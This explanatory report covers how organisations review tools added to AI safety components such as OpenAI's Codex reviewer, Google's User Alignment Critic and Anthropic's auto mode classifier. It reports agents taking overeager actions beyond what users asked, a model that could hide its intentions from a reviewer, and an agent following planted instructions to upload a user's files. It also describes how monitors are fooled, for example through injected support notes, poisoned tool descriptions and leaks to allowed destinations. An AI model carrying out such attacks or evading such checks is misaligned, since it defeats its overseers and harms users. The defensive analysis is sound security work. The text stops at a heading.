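# How organisations review new tools for deployed AI safety components

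## What is a safety component, and what changes when it gets a new tool?

A safety component is a part of a deployed AI product meant to detect, block or escalate harmful use or harmful actions. Examples include a filter that checks messages to a chatbot for attempts to write malware, and a second AI agent that approves or refuses a coding agent's proposed actions. The EU AI Act gives the term its own legal meaning. Operators continue to change these components after launch, sometimes by adding a new tool. A tool is a function that a model can call to fetch information or act on another system, such as a lookup in a customer database or a request to another company's service.

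An organisation can carry out two kinds of review before making the change. A security review examines how someone could attack or misuse the change and what an attacker would gain. A product review examines whether the change serves its purpose and how it affects users, accuracy, cost and policy when it works as designed. AI companies publish a good deal about how tools work and how agents should use them, but little about the tools their own safety components use. The account below of how tools work therefore comes from published sources, while most of what follows about their effect on a safety component is inferred from that account.

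### From a text classifier to an agent that looks things up

The simplest safety component reads text and returns a label. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that do this. They are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models, and each checks for one type of policy violation during the conversation. When a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's systems can add instructions to the main model's prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response. Users who show a pattern of violations can lose their accounts. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service likewise runs both the user's prompt and the model's completion through a group of classification models. It is easy to define the limits of a component like this, because its only output is a label and an outsider can influence that label only through the text.

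Components that supervise agents take in more information. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) defines a guard model $G$ as one that takes the agent's task $x$ and its trajectory $\tau_t$, the record of the run up to step $t$, and returns a judgement $r_t = G(x, \tau_t)$ on whether the execution is safe, sometimes with guidance for the agent. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, checks one action at a time. It receives the original instruction, the current state of the interface and a proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe before it runs. If the guardrail blocks the action, it also returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another. In this design, the surrounding software still supplies everything the guardrail judges.

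The harder case is a component that gathers its own evidence. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one for Codex, the company's coding agent, which works inside a sandbox (an environment with limited access to files and the network). When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow the action. The reviewer can make read-only checks for missing context, though it rarely does.

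Being able to look things up does not necessarily make a component better. *ToolSafe* (2026) compared guardrail models with guardrail agents, which run their own workflow to check behaviour against checklists. One such agent, AGrail, took roughly eight times as long per check as a guardrail model and was substantially worse at detecting unsafe tool calls. The delay is more likely to apply elsewhere than the detection result, because the paper proposes a rival guardrail model and its general-purpose test is poorly suited to agents built for particular domains.

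### How a tool call works

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a language model uses a tool by writing a structured request, which other software carries out, and the result is then added to the conversation. In an invented example, a chat service has an abuse classifier that reads conversations, and the operator adds a lookup called `get_account_history`, which returns an account's age, its earlier violations and any notes from support staff. A call to this tool works as follows.

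1. The operator's application sends the model the conversation, together with the tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema of the arguments it accepts.
2. Instead of a verdict, the model returns a request that names the tool and supplies a user ID.
3. The application runs the lookup. It presents a credential to the database, such as the key of a service account, and the database allows whatever that credential allows, whether the classifier needs it or not.
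4. The application adds the result to the model's context (the text from which the model produces its next output) and calls the model again.
5. The model returns its verdict, or asks for another lookup.

The model receives the tool's schema and results, but never its code. If an engineer rewrites the lookup and leaves the description alone, the model's input doesn't change until a result comes back. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, tool definitions go into the system message, the part of the input that normally holds the operator's instructions. Adding a tool therefore changes the component's input in every conversation it judges, even if it never calls the tool.

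Many tools now arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications discover and call tools that servers offer. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits when it announced the current version in July. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the AI application, or host, creates one client for each server. The client requests the server's list of tools and later calls a tool by name. A server may run on the same machine or belong to another company. Approval is harder because a server can add or modify tools while the application is running. The application can subscribe to notices of these changes, but the protocol does not guarantee their delivery. MCP also has no point at which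 policy decides whether a call may proceed. Microsoft described that gap in an April 2026 post and offered a toolkit to fill it.

### Read tools, write tools and the capability surface

A read tool fetches information without changing the system it reads from. A write tool has side effects, such as sending a message, editing a record or suspending an account. OpenAI's guide gives an example of each: a function that gets account details for a user ID and one that issues a refund.

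MCP lets a server label whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. A tool without labels is treated as risky on all four. But the labels are only hints. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warned that a server can mark a tool read-only and still delete files, and advised developers to put real guarantees in network controls or sandboxing. An operator who wants `get_account_history` to stay read-only should therefore give it a credential that cannot write.

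A tool that only reads data can also cause harm, because the request itself carries information. If a classifier checks a suspicious web address with an outside reputation service, it reveals to the service's operator which address is under suspicion. The Model Context Protocol's specification for tools, *Tools* (2026), recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before a call to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks, but a safety component that works in the background usually has no user to show the inputs to.

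The capability surface of a component is everything it can read, change or contact through its tools, credentials and network access, including by combining them. Reviewing tools one at a time misses the combinations. In the March post, the MCP project observed that an email search is neither safe nor dangerous alone, and it cited the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone who controls a piece of the content it reads. Researchers showed this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that executes code. A safety component is exposed to untrusted content from the start, because its job is to read what possible abusers write. The account lookup adds access to private data. Any later tool that can send a request to an outside address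 adds the third element, even if that tool looked trivial to whoever approved it.

A risk profile is the written record of what could go wrong with a component, how likely and how bad that would be, and which safeguards the assessment assumes are in place. For the text-only classifier, it might list missed malware requests and false alarms about security researchers, and assume that the classifier reads only the conversation. That assumption becomes false as soon as the lookup goes live, even if nobody updates the document. Anthropic has described revising its safeguards for a tool in its main product. Evaluations before the launch of its computer use tool showed that the tool could augment spam, so the company built new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Its post doesn't describe a similar revision for a classifier's tools.

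### One lookup, four changes

With `get_account_history`, the classifier can consider an account's past as well as the current conversation. A question about evading antivirus software may mean something different from a ten-year-old corporate account than from an account with two malware warnings, and the conversation alone may not show the difference. Some harms are almost impossible to detect without some kind of lookup. For example, Anthropic compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. But account history can also mislead the classifier. If one of the malware warnings was a mistake, the classifier is more likely to misjudge the new question after seeing it.

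The new tool also gives the classifier access to more data. Before the change, it could read only one conversation. Now its requests run under a credential for the accounts database, and if the model fills in the user ID, it can request anybody's history. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make a model supply arguments that the application already has. The advice concerns reliability, but following it here also limits access, because the model cannot request anyone else's history if the application inserts the ID of the user under review.

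A new tool can also change who is able to influence the verdict. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, for instance in a tool's output, that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. It works because language models cannot reliably tell a legitimate instruction from one that an attacker has embedded in a web page or an email. The text-only classifier was already exposed through the conversation, and the lookup also exposes it to anyone whose words end up in an account record. For example, weeks before doing anything abusive, a user could write to support that the account belongs to an approved security tester and that reviewers should clear all flags. If an employee pastes the message into the account notes, it later reaches the classifier as the output of an internal database. Whoever writes the tool's description could also influence the classifier, since the model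 may follow instructions hidden there. Microsoft's post lists this as "tool poisoning".

Telling the model to ignore such text is a weak defence. Microsoft tested an agent protected only by written safety instructions with 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The exact rate deserves little weight because the test was internal and Microsoft published it alongside its own remedy, but the conclusion that instructions are not a security boundary does not depend on the exact rate.

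Finally, the classifier used to need only its own model, but now it also needs a database, a network connection, a valid credential and a result in the expected format. Every call adds at least one round trip. When a lookup fails under MCP, the server reports an error, and the specification recommends passing that error to the model. Unless the operator has written a rule for this case, how to handle the error is left to the model.

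A component fails open if it lets an action through when it cannot complete a check, and fails closed if it blocks the action. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), an outside account of the Codex reviewer, diagrams a timed-out review as a denial, which is failing closed. According to OpenAI's documentation, the main agent is notified of timeouts separately from refusals, with a note that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Failing closed stops legitimate work whenever the database is slow, but failing open gives attackers a reason to slow it down. As a compromise, the invented classifier could judge the text alone, but only if somebody has kept testing how well it performs without the lookup.

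A protective system can fail because of a change to something it relies on, as happened at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions made it output multiple entries into a file that the company's Bot Management system used, which doubled the file's size (Cloudflare, 2025). The new size exceeded the software's limit, and the software crashed (Cloudflare, 2025, quoted in Willison, 2025). Visitors to customers' sites got error pages. The case is an analogy, since it involved neither an attacker nor a tool call.

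### Why the stakes differ from those of an assistant

If a lookup gives an ordinary assistant bad information, the user gets a bad answer and may well notice. In a safety component, the same error makes the product wrongly allow or block something, and a person who benefits from a wrong approval has no reason to complain. Many of the people who deal with a safety component also want it to fail, so an operator should expect them to look for ways to influence its verdict through a tool's output.

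Often no person checks the component's decisions and catches its errors. OpenAI says that Codex sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often with the reviewing agent than with manual approval. The feature is meant to reduce these stops, but this also means that a misled reviewing agent approves actions that a person would previously have seen. Anthropic's classifiers also have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models handle text), so a small change in their error rate affects a great many conversations.

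An outage removes the protection more visibly, and people then improvise. After the Cloudflare failure, Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected organisations, including what emergency routing changes they had made, who had approved them, and whether anyone planned to undo them.

Other layers of protection reduce these risks. OpenAI calls its reviewer "not a deterministic security guarantee" and wants it to complement sandboxing and monitoring, which keep working if the reviewer errs. How much protection remains depends on the assumptions behind the other layers. If a coding agent's risk profile lists the reviewer as a safeguard, giving the reviewer a new tool can make that profile out of date too, even though the coding agent itself hasn't changed.

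## What tools do safety components in use today have?

Most safety components that companies have publicly described have few or no tools. The reviewer agent in OpenAI's Codex can run its own read-only checks. Google's checker for Chrome's browsing agent and the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, work mainly from what the surrounding software gives them. Anthropic's image matching makes one fixed database lookup. The companies have documented what these components receive and decide, but have published much less about how they chose the tools.

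### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

According to OpenAI, Codex must submit certain actions to the reviewer: commands that need permissions beyond the sandbox, blocked network requests, file edits outside the permitted folders, some MCP tool calls, and visits to new websites. The reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

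OpenAI publishes Codex's source code, so outsiders can read the reviewer's original permissions. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the code change that introduced the reviewer in March 2026, put it in a read-only sandbox and gave it no way to ask for more access. The reviewer also ignored any command rules set by the user or project, because such rules could influence it or silently approve its commands. Its prompt told it to treat the transcript, tool results and proposed action as untrusted evidence, not as instructions.

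The code also limited the reviewer to about 10,000 tokens of conversation and another 10,000 of tool calls and results, so that long outputs could not displace the user's messages. The code prioritised these messages because they show what the user authorised. If they alone exceeded the limit, the code dropped the whole transcript, and the reviewer could use only the proposed action and its own checks.

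The first version of the reviewer was read-only but could still have network access. If an organisation had set a list of network addresses that Codex could contact, the reviewer inherited that list, along with any addresses approved during the session. With such a list in place, the reviewer could read local files, read untrusted text and contact the listed addresses, a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". This is an inference from the code, not a reported attack, and the list limits where data could go. But someone who assessed only the reviewer's file permissions would have missed its network access.

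Codex can attach a justification to its request, and a follow-up change limited how that text reaches the reviewer. Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* kept the justification in the structured description of the action and stopped the software from also inserting it as free text when Codex retried.

The reviewer approves or denies an action and gives its reasons. The policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lets low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed if no rule forbids them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical-risk actions. The component also blocks the action if the review times out or if the software cannot build the prompt, run the review or parse the answer.

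After a denial, Codex receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it. Although the reviewer's own tools cannot change anything, its approval lets the main agent make changes.

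Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) published OpenAI's test results in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

To check for needless refusals, the team ran the reviewer on internal requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the team used synthetic cases to estimate how many the reviewer catches:

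- It denied 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting.
- It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, counting only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside addresses. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the figure was 90.2%. The team considered most of the missed cases not serious enough to block.

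Neither figure measures how often an attacker could fool the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found cases of this in red-teaming, where testers play the attacker, but gave no rate. They also warned that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model can write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

The figures are also out of date. In April the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. *The End of Code Review* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that it now runs on a specialised model. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a patch of 5 August gave the reviewer safer defaults for models with strong hacking abilities.

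### Google's User Alignment Critic

Google limits what its checker for Chrome's agent can read. The agent plans its actions by reading web pages, any of which may contain a prompt injection. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), of Chrome's security team, describes a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the planning model proposes, such as adding a shirt to a shopping cart. The critic approves the action if it serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it otherwise. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a web page cannot poison it directly. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that its job is also simpler.

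An attacker may still be able to reach the critic indirectly. The planning model has read the page, and the metadata describes the action it chose. If the metadata includes a web address or text that the agent is about to type, an attacker who has taken over the planning model could use it to pass some text to the critic. This is an inference, because Google hasn't published which fields the metadata contains.

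Google uses other components for work the critic cannot do. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for injections and can block actions that stem from hostile content. Unlike the model that approves actions, this classifier has to read the attacker's text. A variant of the critic decides whether the agent may open a site it hasn't yet used for the task. Chrome also limits model-generated web addresses to known public ones, because an invented address could leak private data.

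Parker doesn't describe any tools that the critic can call. After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the planning model, which can return control to the user if its plans keep failing. Google's post gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate for the critic.

### Anthropic's auto mode classifier

Claude Code was designed to ask its user before running commands or changing files, but users accept 93% of these prompts. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions skip the classifier, including file searches, other read-only tools, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it.

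The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance through a claim that the user had implicitly agreed. Anthropic also removes tool outputs because hostile text usually arrives through them.

Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs those outputs. For example, an agent might read a file that contains an instruction to send secret keys to an outside address, then try to send them. The classifier never receives the file, but the attempt is plainly something the user didn't ask for. Without the outputs, however, the classifier cannot always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named it, the agent may have found the job in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance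 to injection.

The company also found that adding the agent's prose and tool results made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read. Given only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic reports these error rates:

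| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from real incidents, but it is only about nine of 52 actions, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

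In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A new lookup would probably not have helped, because the missing information was what the user meant.

Anthropic later gave auto mode's classifier more information, a rare public example of this kind of change to a deployed safety component. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by adding context about the environment. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.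 Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the repository's git status, which lists changed files.

Apollo then tested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic added rules about handling data at the same time as the lookups, so the result does not isolate the lookups' effect. Anthropic's post also gives no new false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the classifier now blocks more legitimate work.

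The same post compares auto mode with people and with Codex. A research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during a coding task. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

The comparison with Codex comes from a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex reviewer. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no permission checks, so the test provides little evidence about Anthropic's classifier. It provides more evidence about Codex, where the success rate was 19.03% with neither sandbox nor reviewer. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

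### A plain lookup and an agent that only reports

A safety component can use outside data without reading outside text. For example, Anthropic checks image hashes against databases of known abuse images. The comparison needs no language model, so it cannot follow instructions written in an image. Someone could still influence the check by changing a database or by altering an image enough to change its hash. Anthropic does not specify the type of hash, which determines how much alteration that takes. The check also misses images that are not in the databases.

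At the other extreme, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that reads a great deal but cannot act on its conclusions. When monitoring software flags unusual behaviour by Codex, the agent searches Codex's logs for the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any network blocks. An injection in a logged tool result could mislead the agent, but the security team reviews its analysis and decides whether the case is serious.

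| Component | What it reads | What it can call | What it decides | After a refusal or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex reviewer (OpenAI) | User messages, visible agent updates, tool calls and outputs, the proposed action | Read-only checks, which OpenAI says are rare; the first version could also use Codex's approved network addresses | Whether an action outside the sandbox may run | Errors and timeouts stop the action; repeated denials end the turn |
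| User Alignment Critic (Google) | Metadata about the proposed action | No tools described | Whether the action may run | The agent replans, or returns control to the user |
| Auto mode classifier (Anthropic) | User messages and tool calls; more recently, repository visibility and git status | Repository checks, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the classifier or other software runs them | Whether the action may run | The agent tries another way; three blocks in a row or twenty in a session bring back manual approval |
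| Image matching (Anthropic) | Hashes of uploaded images | One fixed database lookup | Whether the image matches a known one | Not published |
| Security triage agent (OpenAI) | Codex logs, including tool results | Log searches | Nothing alone; it advises the security team | The security team reviews its analysis |

### More context, more exposure

Extra context can correct a wrong verdict. At launch, Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow a risky action if it didn't have enough information about the user's environment. For example, commands that look the same may send code to a team's private repository, which is routine, or to a public one, which may be a leak.

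OpenAI found a similar benefit in code review. A GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code. That reviewer does not face users who want it to fail, so the finding supports only part of the case for giving tools to a safety component.

Each new source of context also gives someone a way to influence the safety component's verdict. Vetting the tool alone does not remove this risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but still loads a poisoned file. Codex's reviewer can receive text from such a file because the transcript it reads includes tool outputs. Google and Anthropic keep this kind of text away from the models that approve actions, so those models make some decisions without knowing why the agent proposed the action.

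Tool outputs made Anthropic's classifier worse, while the later repository checks appear to have made it better. A likely explanation is that these sources differ in who controls them and how much their contents can vary. A repository's visibility comes from the hosting service and has only a few possible values. A tool output can contain any text, including text written by an attacker. Git status falls in between because it includes file names, and an attacker may have chosen some of them.

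By the same reasoning, the invented `get_account_history` tool could be made safer by returning the account's age and number of confirmed violations as fixed fields and leaving out the notes from support staff. The classifier would then never receive a user's claim, true or false, to be an approved security tester. To identify real testers, the operator could add a yes-or-no field that only certain employees can set.

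Who decides when a lookup happens also matters. Codex's reviewer chooses its own checks, so it can follow up on something unexpected, but hostile text can also influence where it looks. Software that always fetches the git status before certain commands gives an attacker less to influence, but it provides only the facts its designers expected to need.

### Who approved these tool sets?

The companies' accounts of these components do not identify who approved the tool sets or whether the tools went through a security review, a product review or both. The closest thing to a record is in OpenAI's public code, where the description of the first version of the reviewer lists its permissions and explains that the reviewer inherits network access so that it can use the same approved addresses during a review. The description does not include a risk assessment or the name of anyone who accepted that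 access. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer is "conservative enough for our security teams", so those teams evidently had a view of its behaviour, but this does not establish that they reviewed its tools.

Google's browser security team explains why the company withholds web content from the critic, but not how the company would decide whether to give the critic another source of information. Anthropic explains which test results led it to add the repository checks, but not who approved the checks, whether anyone examined file names as a route for injection, or what the classifier does when a check fails.

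## What does a security review of a new tool examine?

A security review examines what an attacker could gain from a new tool and what would stop them. Government cyber agencies, cloud providers and AI companies have published general checks for the tools that agents use. Their guidance does not deal separately with the tools that safety components use, so applying the checks to those tools is an inference.

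### Tracing a path from source to sink

Reviewers usually start with a threat model, a structured account of who might attack a system, how, and why. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to model threats before they deploy an agent and to base their tests on the result.

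OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one method, source-sink analysis, which could be applied to a safety component's new tool. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs both, so a defender can stop it by blocking either one.

1. List what the component can already reach, then add the new tool with its credential and network access.
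2. List the sources, meaning everyone who can write text that reaches the component, including through the tool's description and results.
3. List the sinks, such as sending data out or changing a record.
4. Trace every path from a source to a sink, including paths that run through several tools.
5. For each path, find a control that still works if the model is fooled, such as a credential that cannot write.
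6. Attack the paths in a test environment, and record in the risk profile any that remain open.

A safety component always has at least one sink, because its verdict can let someone else's action go ahead. An attacker who turns a block into an approval has succeeded even if the component itself cannot send or change anything. With the invented `get_account_history` lookup, for example, text planted in the support notes could lead the component to clear a flag.

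Automated checks may not cover harm that arises when several tools are used together. Microsoft acknowledged in April that its toolkit for MCP did not yet correlate sequences of calls that are harmful in combination, even though policy allows each call individually.

### What can the tool reach, and under whose identity?

A tool can have much more access than its purpose requires. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the example of a server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users gave the server blanket access, so its tools could read private repositories and write to public ones. A malicious or compromised tool could then publish private code without the user's knowledge.

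The same mismatch could arise in a safety component. Anthropic's auto mode classifier now takes into account whether a repository is public. If an operator fetched that fact through a server with blanket access, a component that needed only a yes or no could read private code and publish it. The reviewer therefore has to examine what the credential allows as well as what the tool is for.

Reviewers next check whose authority the tool uses. In an invented scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow inherits the agent's privileges and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions were taken under a trusted identity. Security specialists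 call this pattern a "confused deputy", where someone with few rights gets a trusted program to use its greater rights for them.

An abuse classifier could become a confused deputy because it can read account histories that the user under review cannot. If the user persuades it to look up someone else's account, its output may reveal something about that account, even if the output is only a label. The operator can prevent such lookups by having the application, rather than the classifier, insert the user ID.

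The six agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity, its own keys and only the permissions its task requires. They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up, since an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* advises that a policy outside the model authorise every call, taking into account both the agent's identity and the user behind the request.

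AWS's advice needs care when applied to a safety component, because the user behind the request may be the suspect. The component needs records of suspected violations that this user may have no right to see. A sensible arrangement would give the component its own limited identity and use the suspect's identity only to restrict which record it can fetch.

### What data leaves?

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick a model into opening a web address that contains private information, which the attacker then reads in the site's logs. Restricting the model to a list of trusted sites helps only partly, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere.

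OpenAI checks whether an independent web index, built without access to users' conversations, already contains the exact address an agent is trying to open. If it does, the agent can open the page automatically. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. This check protects against leaks through the address itself but does not make the page's content trustworthy.

A component that investigates suspicious links could not easily adopt this safeguard. A link an attacker made for a single victim is not in any index, and a new phishing page may not be either. The component would often have to skip the addresses it most needs to check, and it may have no user to ask. Someone also has to connect each new tool to the safeguard, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that some developers inside OpenAI might not know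 about the safeguard.

Data can also leak to a destination the organisation has approved. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own programming interface, which it needs to work. According to Anthropic, a third party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

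Anthropic concluded that adding a domain to a list of allowed domains grants access to every function reachable there. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

The first version of OpenAI's Codex reviewer inherited the coding agent's approved network addresses. By Anthropic's reasoning, it also inherited every function available at those addresses, including any that accept uploads. A list written for a coding agent may therefore be too permissive for a component that makes read-only checks. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that limits connections to specific resources and access methods. With such a proxy, an operator could let a component search a link scanner's existing results but not submit new links to it.

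### Who controls the code?

Anthropic separates local tools from remote ones. An organisation can read a local tool's code and pin its version, so that the organisation keeps running the code it reviewed. A remote tool, such as an MCP server that another company hosts, can change after approval. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It advises treating any others as untrusted and running them on fake data first.

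Even a trial on fake data could miss a delayed attack if the trial is short. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an AI application to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server offered a harmless tool description at installation. After its second use, it replaced that description with a hostile one that led the application to expose messages from the trusted server. A review of the trusted server alone would have found nothing wrong.

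According to AWS, a common mistake is to assess remote MCP servers as if they were local tools. The NSA advises organisations to use a local server whenever they process private data. A change to a remote tool could alter a safety component's verdicts for every user at once, without any action by the operator. An operator can pin the code of its own `get_account_history` tool but not that of an outside reputation service, so it needs to check the outside service again after approving it.

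Some local tools load new software packages while running, so the organisation has to pin those as well. Microsoft warns that a local server may have too much access to files, system processes and environment variables, which are settings that often hold secret keys. Making a tool easier to audit can also leave it less isolated. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine partly because they were hard to audit there, and they now run directly on the user's computer.

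Code that the organisation wrote itself deserves particular scrutiny. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up, but in the Cowork case the custom proxy around it failed. A lookup that engineers write for one safety component is also custom code, and few outsiders will have tested it.

### Who can write what the tool returns?

Anthropic explains that the code of any outside resource may do harm, and its content may contain instructions that the model follows. Reading a connector's source code, verifying signatures and pinning versions address only the code, so an audit of the connector does not cover the data that passes through it.

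The hypothetical account lookup shows why the reviewer needs both checks. It could run locally, on pinned code that the operator wrote, and still return notes that repeat a customer's claims. The reviewer should therefore find out who can influence each field. Even a number may not be safe, because if reports from other users increase an account's violation count, a group could file false reports to get a rival blocked.

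PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* demonstrates a prompt injection attack on an AI tool for "know your customer" checks, which firms use to verify clients. The tool combined sensitive personal data with several other sources, one of which included internet text containing the injection. The injection made the model produce an image link designed to leak data. PromptArmor staged the attack, so the example does not show how often such attacks happen. But a safety component that gathers outside evidence about a suspect would face a similar risk, because the suspect may be able to publish some of that evidence.

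The NSA recommends treating the output of every tool as untrusted, even if the organisation has vetted the tool, and filtering it before the next step. Anthropic inspects tool results before they reach the model, although this adds a delay, because an attack may not be detectable from the logs afterwards. For example, after a successful prompt injection against an abuse classifier, the logs might show only an ordinary lookup and verdict.

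Filters are unlikely to catch every prompt injection. OpenAI reports that the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories, and that recognising them is as hard as detecting a lie. One such attack on ChatGPT in 2025 worked in half of the tests. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what a successful attack can achieve, and asking what controls would apply to a human in the same role. For instance, a human customer service agent can issue refunds only up to a set amount.

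An operator could limit the abuse classifier in a similar way. Account history could make the classifier stricter, but could never clear a message that it would have blocked on the text alone. Users would then gain nothing by falsely claiming to be security testers. But genuine testers would gain nothing either, and recognising them may have been a reason to add the lookup. The rule also does nothing about false reports against a rival.

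### What happens when the tool fails, or someone makes it fail?

Attackers can overload an MCP server with malformed requests or with legitimate tasks that are needlessly complex. The NSA says these attacks are hard to distinguish from heavy normal use. The component can worsen the overload if it keeps retrying calls to the failing server. Microsoft warns that an agent's repeated retries can bring down other services, and that MCP has no circuit breaker, a mechanism that stops calls after repeated failures.

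The six agencies recommend that an agent stop when it is uncertain and pass the case to a person, and that it keep some functions running when others fail. A component that checks millions of messages could overwhelm its human reviewers during an outage, so the operator also needs a rule for cases that nobody can review in time.

For a safety component, the reviewer should deliberately slow the database down, disconnect it, and make it return malformed or oversized records. Each time, the reviewer records the component's verdict as well as the error. Empty results need a separate test. If the lookup returns nothing both when an account has no violations and when the database is down, the model may treat an outage as a clean record.

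AWS recommends rate limits, which cap how often an agent can call a tool, for security as well as to save money. In a safety component, a badly designed limit could be a weakness. If all users share one allowance, an attacker can use it up and stop the lookups for everyone. Giving each user a separate allowance makes this harder, though an attacker with many accounts could still do it.

Reviewers also need to check the tool's error messages. AWS describes immature systems in which raw errors reveal internal addresses or a database's structure to the agent. Some safety components explain their refusals to the agent they supervise, and those explanations could pass on the same details.

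### How Microsoft vets a server before publication

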